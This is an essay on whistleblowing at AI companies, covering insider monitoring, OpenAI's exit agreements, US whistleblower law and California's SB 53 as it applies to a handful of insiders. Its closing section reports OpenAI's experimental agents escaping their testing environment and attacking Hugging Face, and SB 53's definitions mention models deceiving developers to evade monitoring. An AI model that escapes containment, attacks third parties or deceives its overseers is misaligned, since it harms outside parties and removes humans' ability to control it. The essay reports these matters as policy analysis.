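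The risk of theft gives AI companies a good reason to monitor their staff as well as restrict access. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model without paying to develop it. Training methods and product plans are worth stealing too. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model* that the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder at the company's offices. Cross (2026) adds in *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* that a security team found the device in an executive conference room during a routine sweep, and that OpenAI used its own models to analyse the data on it. Prosecutors allege that the engineer used a workplace tool and his spouse's chatbot account to research how to build and conceal such devices.

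### Can monitoring tell a thief from a reporter?

An engineer who copies test logs for a regulator does the same thing on a computer as one who copies them for a rival. Either may open files they don't normally need or contact someone outside the company.

The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, while evidence of a misreported test may fit on a few pages. A company can therefore block very large transfers with little risk of catching a whistleblower. Trade secrets are harder to protect this way, because a valuable training method may also fit on a few pages.

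A file's destination would be a better sign of whistleblowing than its size. But a system that recognises a message to a regulator and lets it through has already recorded who reported, and improving its accuracy would make that record of whistleblowers more complete. The system also could not determine whether the law protects the report, because that depends partly on what the employee reasonably believed.

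OpenAI's reported use of ChatGPT is also hard to justify as a defence against theft of the weights. It starts from a news article, so it is likely to find people who talk to the press, which someone stealing weights for a rival has no reason to do. Some of the people it finds will have leaked product plans for no good reason, but others will have described a danger that the public ought to know about.

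If software cannot separate the two, much depends on who may order a search and who sees the result. Barclays' whistleblowing policy sensibly allowed the bank to trace an anonymous reporter only if its investigators found the allegations both false and malicious, and in practice the compliance department made that decision. The rule failed because the security team went ahead when the chief executive said he had clearance. Still, his search involved several people who could have refused or told someone. A manager with access to a model that reads everyone's messages could run a similar search alone in minutes. To detect such searches, the company would need to log them and have someone outside management review the logs.

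### Anonymous reports that reached the public

Monitoring has not stopped people from talking. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, tracked 30 selected anonymous cases between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes the 16 that concerned AI safety, all of which became public through journalists.

Several anonymous disclosures about AI companies had serious consequences. An anonymous Meta employee disclosed a 200-page policy that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta then revised the policy, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. AIWI credits that disclosure with prompting scrutiny in Congress.

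AIWI's evidence is better at showing that anonymous reports can matter than at showing how often they do. AIWI selected its published cases from more than 70 it had reviewed, relied on public sources, and did not ask the companies to corroborate the cases. The data would not include insiders who stayed silent or whose employers identified them before a story appeared. AIWI also lists events that followed a story without showing that the story caused them. For example, French police raided the offices of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, days after one article, but they had probably started preparing before it appeared. Some of the sources did not work for AI companies, including federal employees, a former Pentagon official and the leaders of nonprofits.

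For a group of five, the most important gap is that AIWI counts how many people spoke but not how many could have. Only one person disclosed the Meta policy, but many people must have seen it, because the company's legal and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved it. More than 30 current and former workers described requests for child sexual abuse material on xAI's systems, which is at least six times as many people as a five-person project would have.

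Two cases involved very small teams. xAI's safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025, but the story's sources were more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and the social network X, so most of them must have worked elsewhere in the two companies. OpenAI also disbanded a seven-person team responsible for promoting its mission, which colleagues outside the team would have noticed. In both cases, an anonymous reporter could have been someone outside the team who saw what happened to it.

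The disclosure of OpenAI's leak-hunting tool is the case most likely to have involved only a handful of insiders. The disclosure came from a single source, and a security team has good reason to tell few people how it looks for leakers.

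## OpenAI's exit agreements and the law on contracts that silence staff

A company can't monitor insiders after they leave, but it can ask them to sign agreements restricting what they say before they go. A non-disclosure agreement, which most technology companies use, forbids revealing confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is based on public facts.

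In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to accept lifelong nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms or risk losing their shares. US law already prevented the company from enforcing some of these terms, but that may not have reassured people with millions of dollars at stake.

### The exit agreements

Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that the agreement barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. In an example that Whistleblower Network News quotes, Piper wrote that someone could break it by telling a friend that the company's latest public research paper was poor. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

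Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has earned by working there long enough. Staff at start-ups think of it as pay they have already received. At OpenAI, then valued at about $80 billion, equity often made up most of what an employee expected to earn. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, refused to sign the exit agreement even though he believed this meant giving up a huge sum.

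A second Vox story drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. One letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their shares, and in two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When an employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative insisted on the deadline. After another employee refused to sign and sought a lawyer, OpenAI went from threatening to cancel his shares to telling him he would be unable to sell them.

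The new threat, exclusion from share sales, was probably the stronger one. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell shares on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional chance to sell, and company documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part. A former employee excluded from every tender offer would hold valuable shares but be unable to sell them, while OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity. One former employee, replying to the 2024 post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, recalled that the company had also not allowed them to donate their shares or pass them to a colleague.

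Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the day after the first story and said he had not known about the threat to cancel equity. Vox then found his signature on 2023 documents that allowed the company to cancel it. CNBC (2024) reported that on 23 May the company told former staff it would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from theirs.

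The company did not release people whose clauses were "mutual", meaning that it had also promised not to criticise them. Such clauses had probably been negotiated, so the people still bound were probably senior and knew more than most. Some of those it released were unsure what they could say. One wrote under the *Canaries* post that OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, so they had to ask permission to say that they were now free to criticise the company. Vox also noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop excluding people from share sales. The company said only that former employees had always been eligible to sell and that it did not expect this to change.

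### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about AI. A former OpenAI engineer who signed it, Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, later gave the full text to the US Senate. The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, yet their contracts let them raise concerns only with the companies themselves. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

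1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and do not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, including in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

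The fourth demand went furthest, but the signatories accepted that staff should first use a company's anonymous process if it had an adequate one. An insider who is one of only five would probably be helped more by the first demand than by anonymity, since it would stop the company from using her shares against her even after it had identified her.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate the agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff waive their right to federal whistleblower awards, according to eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI NDAs Barred Staff from Airing Safety Risks, Say Whistleblowers* (2024). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that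 the terms also appeared to require staff to ask permission before going to a regulator, although OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such reports. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling lawful reports to government, and nine months later he introduced a federal AI whistleblower bill. The SEC usually investigates in private, and it is unclear whether it took up the complaint.

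### What the law already forbade

Suppose the engineer who saw her company report a failed safety test as a pass had signed an agreement like OpenAI's when she left. Three US laws would limit how the company could use it.

The first is SEC Rule 21F-17, under which nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. The ban includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule has one main exception, according to FindLaw's copy, for certain information from a lawyer's work for a client. According to ACC, an association of company lawyers, the SEC has also enforced the rule against companies with no publicly traded shares. This matters for AI developers that are not listed on a stock market.

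The engineer could rely on the rule if the company had used the false test result to attract investors. But the rule would not cover a report about a danger unrelated to securities law, or a report to anyone other than the SEC. The penalties can also be small. In May 2026 the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over about 148 separation agreements, or roughly $1,000 each, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that every case so far has ended in a settlement, so no court has decided whether the wording that the SEC objects to impedes anyone. Some lawyers doubt that the SEC had the power to adopt the rule, a dispute covered in National Law Review's *Still More on Whether the SEC Exceeded Its Authority* (2024).

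The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is broader in one respect, because it covers reports to any federal, state or local official. It protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret law if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employer that doesn't mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements cannot recover extra damages or legal fees if it later sues the employee for taking secrets. The whistleblowers' lawyers listed the Act among the laws that OpenAI's agreements may have broken, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*.

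The immunity would let the engineer hand her test logs to a state regulator if she suspected a crime. It would not protect her if she gave them to a journalist, or if she thought the model was dangerous but knew of no law the company had broken. The wording refers only to trade secret law, so the company could still try to sue her for breach of contract. The immunity also does not excuse breaking into files she had no permission to open.

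California's general whistleblower statute forbids employers to adopt rules that stop staff from reporting suspected violations of law to the government. It also leaves out reports of dangers that break no law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) illustrates this gap with a case much like the engineer's, in which a company finds that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. A creative prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but an employee deciding whether to report it beforehand could not be sure the company had broken any law. California's SB 53 has since extended protection to some reports of catastrophic danger. EU law overrides contracts that waive its whistleblower protections, and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act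 would do the same.

None of these three older laws protects an insider who goes to the public. A court might still refuse to enforce a contract that hid a serious danger, but the engineer would find that out only after the company had sued her.

### Why a void clause can still deter

Suppose the engineer, one of five people who know about the misreported test, owns $20 million in vested shares that she can sell only with the company's consent. Her contract lets the company cancel the shares if she reveals anything confidential, but her lawyer sees only a 5% chance that a court would enforce that term if she reported the test to a regulator.

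If the company tried it anyway, she would have a 5% chance of losing $20 million, an expected loss of $1 million, and might spend another $500,000 on lawyers. Her expected cost would then be $1.5 million, even though the clause is almost certainly void. She may give the risk more weight than that, because the shares are probably most of what she owns.

The company could hurt her more by excluding her from the next tender offer, which wouldn't require going to court. She would keep her shares but might have to hold them for years without knowing what they would eventually be worth. If she would accept $12 million in cash for shares she cannot sell, exclusion costs her $8 million, more than five times as much as the void clause. Excluding her because of a protected disclosure would be unlawful retaliation, but she would have to prove that this was the reason, and the company's documents state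 that it doesn't need a reason to exclude her.

If the company has an 80% chance of identifying her among the five, her expected loss from exclusion is $6.4 million. For someone with the same shares in a group of 5,000 and a 5% chance of being identified, the expected loss is $400,000. The percentages are invented for illustration.

Not everyone who signed OpenAI's agreement saw it this way. One former employee, by then at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, wrote in a comment on the *Canaries* post that the possible financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They had assumed that the agreement did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and thought that OpenAI would only harm itself by suing over it. But having signed had some effect on them, because they wanted a reputation for keeping their word. A void clause can therefore discourage conscientious people, who are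 the most likely to report, from speaking even if they never expect a lawsuit.

Companies may be willing to enforce such terms despite the bad publicity, as Meta did. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a memoir critical of the company, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to stop her promoting it. Transformer describes her on stage in London in late 2025, sealing her lips and gesturing to her fellow speaker whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

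A company can afford to buy the silence of five people much more easily than that of 5,000. Giving $20 million in shares to each of five insiders costs $100 million. Giving the same to 5,000 would cost $100 billion, more than OpenAI was worth in May 2024. A contract is also hard to keep secret when hundreds of people have seen it. Former OpenAI employees eventually showed the company's standard exit papers to a journalist, and the news caused an uproar among staff the company still needed. With five insiders, a company could negotiate each agreement privately, and if it had automated most of its other work, it would have fewer employees to upset.

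### The case for confidentiality, and where companies now draw the line

AI companies do have secrets worth protecting. When OpenAI published its current whistleblowing policy in January 2026, it distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and cited the technology's importance to US national security. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection, warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. Even the Right to Warn signatories agreed that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a training method, which a rival could copy, than for the fact that a model failed a safety test. But according to The Information, AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have also cited the risk to trade secrets in lobbying against laws that contain whistleblower protections.

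Non-disparagement clauses are harder to defend, though the ordinary kind has some justification. A former employee can attack a company in public, and the company often cannot answer without legal risk. If the company offers extra severance pay in return for silence, the employee can refuse without losing anything already earned. That defence does not apply to OpenAI's old terms, which put at risk vested equity that employees had already earned.

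Anthropic's severance agreements used to include standard non-disparagement terms. The company now promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose such terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Anyone who signs such a clause may disclose that it exists. OpenAI's January 2026 policy always allows staff to report to an outside authority without telling the company first. It also lists media leaks as misconduct that colleagues should report, and mentions protection for public disclosure only in its EU appendix.

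When AIWI published *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), three other developers, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had not made their whistleblowing policies public. AIWI warns that a company's own policy usually gives staff no rights they can enforce in court, and advises staff to check their equity agreements for terms that let the company take shares back.

Dropping non-disparagement clauses helps people who want to criticise a company using public information. It does much less for the engineer, because everything she knows about the failed test is confidential. Under Anthropic's policy, she could tell a newspaper that she was worried about safety, but her confidentiality agreement could still stop her from explaining why. The former employee at METR thought confidentiality agreements did more than non-disparagement clauses to keep researchers from criticising AI companies.

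Anthropic's policy also requires the company to give at least 200 employees the full version of its reports on the risks of its models. These employees can object if the public version leaves out too much. Until July 2026 the company promised the full version to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed the group because some information relevant to judging the risks might be too sensitive to share so widely.

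## California's SB 53

Before SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, California law gave little protection to an engineer who reported that their company had misreported a safety test. The state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports of lawbreaking, and no law clearly forbade such misreporting. SB 53 makes some false statements about AI risk illegal, and it protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law.

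Section 1107 of the Labor Code defines the terms used in SB 53's whistleblower rules, and section 1107.1 contains the rights and duties. No lawsuit under section 1107.1 seems to have become public by early December 2026, so how it would apply to a company with only five people responsible for safety must largely be inferred from its wording.

### Which companies must comply

The law applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither threshold depends on the number of employees, so a company that replaced all but five of its staff with AI would still have to comply. A five-person start-up that trained a big enough model but fell below the revenue threshold could not retaliate against a whistleblower, though it would not have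 to offer an anonymous reporting channel.

Computing power is an imperfect guide to who builds the most capable models. In January 2026, the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

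Kaplan's statement concerns only most of the models, so it does not put Anthropic outside the law. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training one model above the threshold. Section 1107 also defines catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model", a broader category than frontier models. Training one model above the threshold therefore seems to be enough to protect reports about a company's smaller models too.

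But a company could evidently build a leading model without crossing the threshold. Its employees would then have no protection under SB 53 for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and the Act's ban on misleading safety statements would not apply to the company.

She might not know which position she was in. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing power behind Claude models have typically been too high. Inside a secretive company, only a few people may know the true figure. The statute protects someone who is reasonably mistaken about a danger or a violation, but it makes no allowance for a mistake about whether her employer is a frontier developer.

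### Reports that any employee can make

SB 53 helps most employees indirectly, by creating new legal duties for their employers. Section 1102.5 already protected anyone who reported a suspected violation of law, so it now also protects people who report suspected violations of SB 53.

One of those duties closely fits the engineer's case. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. If the failed test measured whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the company published that the model had passed, the engineer would have reasonable cause to believe the company had broken the law.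 She could report this to any government agency, to her manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate.

Employees can also report, whatever their job title, a large developer that ignores its own published safety framework or a developer that fails to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. This may be the most useful part of the law for a small group, because it protects whichever member notices the violation.

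The company could still do a lot of harm without breaking any of these duties. If its framework allowed it to publish the failed test honestly and release the model anyway, and it did so, there might be no violation to report. A false result also wouldn't count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk if the test measured something less serious, such as whether the model gives bad medical advice.

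### Reports reserved for covered employees

Covered employees can report a danger as well as a violation. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces the definition, which is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes injury, death or loss of property;
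- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people this covers. LawAI points out that anyone working on information security is in some sense responsible for the risk of stolen weights, so a broad reading could include a substantial share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks.

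A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

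The threshold excludes some very dangerous models. A risk of 50 deaths does not meet it. LawAI notes that a model threatening hundreds of people in separate incidents might not qualify, and that a cyberattack directed by a person does not count, however large. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that was already public in much the same form.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the law mostly protects employees only once somebody has been hurt, which seems to confuse the dangers they may report with "critical safety incidents". Most of those incidents do involve actual harm, but the term only determines whose job makes them a covered employee. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects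 that employees would have to show a foreseeable and material risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe that one exists, but even that may be hard to establish. The statute leaves unclear whether a 1% chance of ten thousand deaths is "material", and an employee who is one of five insiders has few colleagues with whom to check the estimate.

### Who is covered if AI assesses the risk?

Suppose a company has five covered employees and then assigns their risk assessments to AI agents. The agents are not employees, so the law doesn't protect them as whistleblowers. It is less clear which humans are covered, because the definition depends on who is responsible for the work, not who does it. On a natural reading, a manager in charge of the agents is covered even without having read anything they wrote, but an engineer who trains the model and happens to open one of their assessments probably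 isn't.

If that is right, the company could reduce the number of covered employees by reorganising. It could make one trusted executive responsible for all catastrophic risk and leave the other four with purely technical jobs. Section 1107 sets no minimum. Having no covered employees would be harder, at least for a large developer, because it must publish how its internal governance ensures that it follows its safety framework, and it would struggle to describe this convincingly with nobody responsible for catastrophic risk.

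A very small company might, however, have a larger proportion of its staff covered than a large one. People in very small companies tend to share jobs, so a court might decide that everyone in a five-person company has some responsibility for safety. It would be unlikely to decide the same about a company with 5,000 employees, many of whom work in sales or payroll. The small company's staff might still not be covered if it had written their job descriptions to prevent this.

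SB 53 does not protect contractors, who would add to the number of witnesses. The February 2025 draft, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), had a whistleblower chapter, and early versions covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. Between 2 and 5 September, days before the final votes, amendments restricted the protections to employees with safety responsibilities. When the San Francisco Public Press asked the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, why, he said he could not recall the details.

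Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had worried about bad publicity and leaks of proprietary information. Gandhi argued that if too many people were protected, very many might abuse the protection. The newspaper says that Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended covering contractors, but the panel's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), only weighed the stronger accountability from covering them against the expense of extra reporting channels and legal frameworks.

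Gandhi's argument depends on the number of potential reporters, so it is much weaker for a company with few insiders. If five employees and ten contractors could see the company's conduct, protecting them all would create fifteen potential reporters, a manageable number. Excluding the contractors would leave two-thirds of the witnesses unprotected, and AI companies often use contractors to try to make models misbehave, which is the kind of work that uncovers dangers. LawAI thinks a court might treat a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period as an employee, but few people would want to risk a career on that. The amendments also left outside evaluators unprotected.

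### Where a report can go

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a danger only if the report goes to certain recipients. According to FindLaw's copy of section 1107.1, these are the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin notes that "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, even though companies must send their own incident reports there. If the danger also involves a violation of law, section 1102.5 protects a report to the office as it would a report to any other government agency.

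For a small group, the most important omission from the law's list of recipients may be ordinary colleagues. Suppose the engineer wants to ask another of the five insiders whether she has misread the test before she reports it. Judging from that list, the conversation does not seem to be a protected disclosure unless the colleague manages her or has authority to investigate, though other employment laws might help her. This gap discourages the corroboration that a regulator would want. With only five insiders, the people who do have authority may also be the ones she is worried about.

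Journalists and the public are not on the list either. The law does not protect covered employees who warn the public, even if the danger is imminent and every authorised recipient has ignored it. Luskin wrongly describes the law as providing this protection.

Section 1107.1 also bars a frontier developer from making or enforcing a rule or contract that prevents covered employees from making these disclosures. Because the ban extends to enforcement, it should cover agreements signed before 2026. A developer also may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5. Other employees have to rely on the older ban in section 1102.5 itself, which applies to rules and policies that prevent such reports. If the engineer is a covered employee, exit papers like OpenAI's old ones could not lawfully stop her from going to the Attorney General,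 but they could still stop her from going to a newspaper.

The San Francisco Public Press points out that the law does not mention companies taking back equity. But section 1107.1 bans retaliation without listing its forms, so a court could reasonably apply it to a company that excluded someone from a share sale for reporting. It is less clear whether someone who reports a danger after leaving the company still counts as a covered employee.

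### An anonymous channel for five people

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a "reasonable internal process" for reporting anonymously. Every month, the company must update the employee who made a report on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.

The monthly updates are useful because they let the reporter see when nothing is happening and go to the Attorney General instead. The quarterly reports make it harder for directors to say later that they didn't know. But a company could release a model before the next quarterly report, and the law does not require it to delay the release.

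LawAI expects companies to be able to identify many of the people who use the anonymous reporting channel, especially if only covered employees have access to it, and notes that the law does not explicitly forbid companies to try. Suppose a company has five covered employees. If one of them runs the channel and a report accuses another, only three people could have written it. Opening the channel to the whole company would help hide who wrote a report that many employees could have written, such as a complaint that the company ignored its safety framework, but would not help someone whose report quotes a restricted log.

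The updates could make an anonymous reporter easier to identify. The company needs some way to deliver them, such as a mailbox that the reporter logs into, and on a five-person project it could be obvious who keeps checking. A well-designed channel run by an outside firm could avoid this, but the statute does not require one. It also does not require the channel to be independent of executives who might be accused.

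SB 53 does less than British rules to stop a company from trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays under the British rules for trying to identify the author of a letter. A whistleblower in California might argue that such an attempt was itself retaliation, or that a policy of making such attempts prevented employees from reporting. Both arguments are possible under section 1107.1, but its wording does not settle whether either would succeed.

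The law also lets an employee use the channel on a good-faith belief, but it bans retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause. LawAI warns that someone could use the channel properly on a sincere hunch, be identified and dismissed, and have no claim under section 1107.1. This gap is more dangerous for someone in a group of five, because anonymity probably wouldn't protect them as it might in a large company.

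### Keeping a report from an accused director

If a report accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person. Read literally, however, the exception does not forbid the company from sharing it.

Even a company that withholds the report from the accused executive must give it to the other directors. Suppose a chief executive sits on a board with a co-founder and two old friends, and the engineer accuses the chief executive of ordering the false test result. The other three directors receive her report within the quarter, and any of them could tell the chief executive about it. The statute does not require them to keep it confidential. Once the chief executive knows what the report contains, he or she may be able to identify the engineer, because few people could have written it.

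The exception would help more if the board had genuinely independent directors, who could investigate without involving the accused, or if the accused were a junior officer with no friends on the board. SB 53 does not require either. The engineer would be safer going straight to the Attorney General, which the law allows.

### What helps a lone reporter most

SB 53's strongest protection for an employee with no colleagues to back up her story is probably the shift in the burden of proof. In court, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

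Suppose the company says it fired her for mishandling files, and the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that it would have done so even without the report. That would be enough for the company to win under the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not", but not under the clear and convincing evidence standard, which requires a high probability. Under the higher standard, any serious doubt about the company's motives counts in her favour, which matters a great deal to a lone reporter because the company controls the personnel records and the other four insiders may be loyal to it.

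California already applied this burden of proof to reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 extends it to reports of catastrophic danger by covered employees.

Having few insiders may even help the engineer with the first step, by making it easier to persuade a court that the company identified her. An employer of 5,000 people can plausibly say it didn't know who sent an anonymous report, but that claim is less believable from an employer with five suspects, especially if it searched for the author. This too is an inference, and it assumes she is willing to admit in court that she wrote the report.

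Automation could give the company a better defense. If it abolished all five jobs because AI agents could do the work, and had planned to do so before she made her report, it might well prove that she would have lost her job anyway. This would be much harder to prove if it dismissed her and kept the other four employees.

She can also ask for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. To get one, she must show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the law. The court must also consider whether the company's behaviour would deter other covered employees from using their rights. That argument could be strong if four other covered employees saw what happened to her, but if she is the only one, there are no others to deter. An appeal does not suspend the injunction, and it may help her more than damages several years later, although the company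 can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

If a whistleblower wins, the court can award her legal fees, but she would have to pay them herself until then and might never recover them if she lost. Luskin objects that section 1107.1 does not spell out back pay or damages and does not override agreements that send disputes to private arbitration. LawAI is more optimistic about compensation, because whistleblowers who win can use remedies elsewhere in California law. The arbitration problem may be worse for a small group, since the other insiders would not learn from a private ruling whether the law works.

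The state's penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. If the state treated each dismissal as one violation, a company that fired all five insiders would face $50,000 in penalties, while one that fired 5,000 would face $50 million. Because the penalty grows with the number of victims, it deters least when there are few insiders to retaliate against. An employee's own lawsuit could cost the company far more, particularly if she had lost valuable shares.

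### Would the state understand the report?

A report about an AI model is useful only if the recipient can understand it and act on it. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, cites a survey in which every respondent from a frontier AI company had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Koch founded AIWI, which ran the survey, and the article does not give the number of respondents. If only a handful answered, their unanimity is weak evidence of what thousands of employees think.

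The law itself gives better reasons for doubt. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of law, which is the situation SB 53's "covered employee" category was created for. The Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour.

Ganz and Koch hope that SB 53 will push California to build expertise, and they report that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI specialist. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues on how to implement the law, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. A few good hires could make a difference, because asking one company for one set of test logs does not take a large staff.

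Employees who report to the state have some guarantee of confidentiality, at least at first, although LawAI says the external channels offer none. Covered employees may use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the Assembly committee's analysis notes that officials must keep a caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review. The bill it analysed also exempted employees' reports to the Attorney General from public records requests. Confidentiality after the initial review is less certain.

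From January 2027, the Attorney General is due to publish an annual, anonymized summary of reports from covered employees. It may give the first public indication of whether anyone uses the law. If only two or three people have made reports, the office may have to omit almost all the useful detail to avoid identifying them.

### Use of the law in 2026

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, the Midas Project. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without following its own safety commitments, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published framework only when they can see that conduct, so they would miss a misreported test that only five people knew about.

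In June, a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company, claiming that it had fired him for warning that its Grok chatbot lacked safeguards against misinformation, discrimination and weapons-related answers. BAM Law, an employment law firm, writes in *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* that he was due to present his findings to company leaders days after he was fired. xAI dismissed him in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so the new protections probably don't cover him. The firm describes section 1102.5 as covering threats to public safety, but LawAI limits it to violations of law. If LawAI is right, Kim may have to show that he reasonably believed xAI was breaking the law. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, after SB 53 took effect.

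California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, shows why the state might need an insider. In July, experimental OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their testing environment. OpenAI says it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack.

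There was at least one potential whistleblower during the escape if someone saw the signs and ignored them, but there may have been none if OpenAI missed them. A covered employee could also have warned beforehand that the testing environment was insecure. SB 53 would have protected that employee for reporting the danger itself only if they had reason to fear more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and many serious cyberattacks fall well short of that.

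According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the Attorney General also complained that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. An employee could have told investigators which records to request. Section 1102.5 protects employees who give a public body information about a suspected violation during an investigation, whether or not they work on safety. CyberScoop's report does not mention a whistleblower.

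The complaint's opening page relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on SB 53. This makes LawAI's worry about the Attorney General's mandate somewhat less serious, because the state may still have grounds to sue over dangerous conduct that breaks no AI-specific rule, if it can find out in time.

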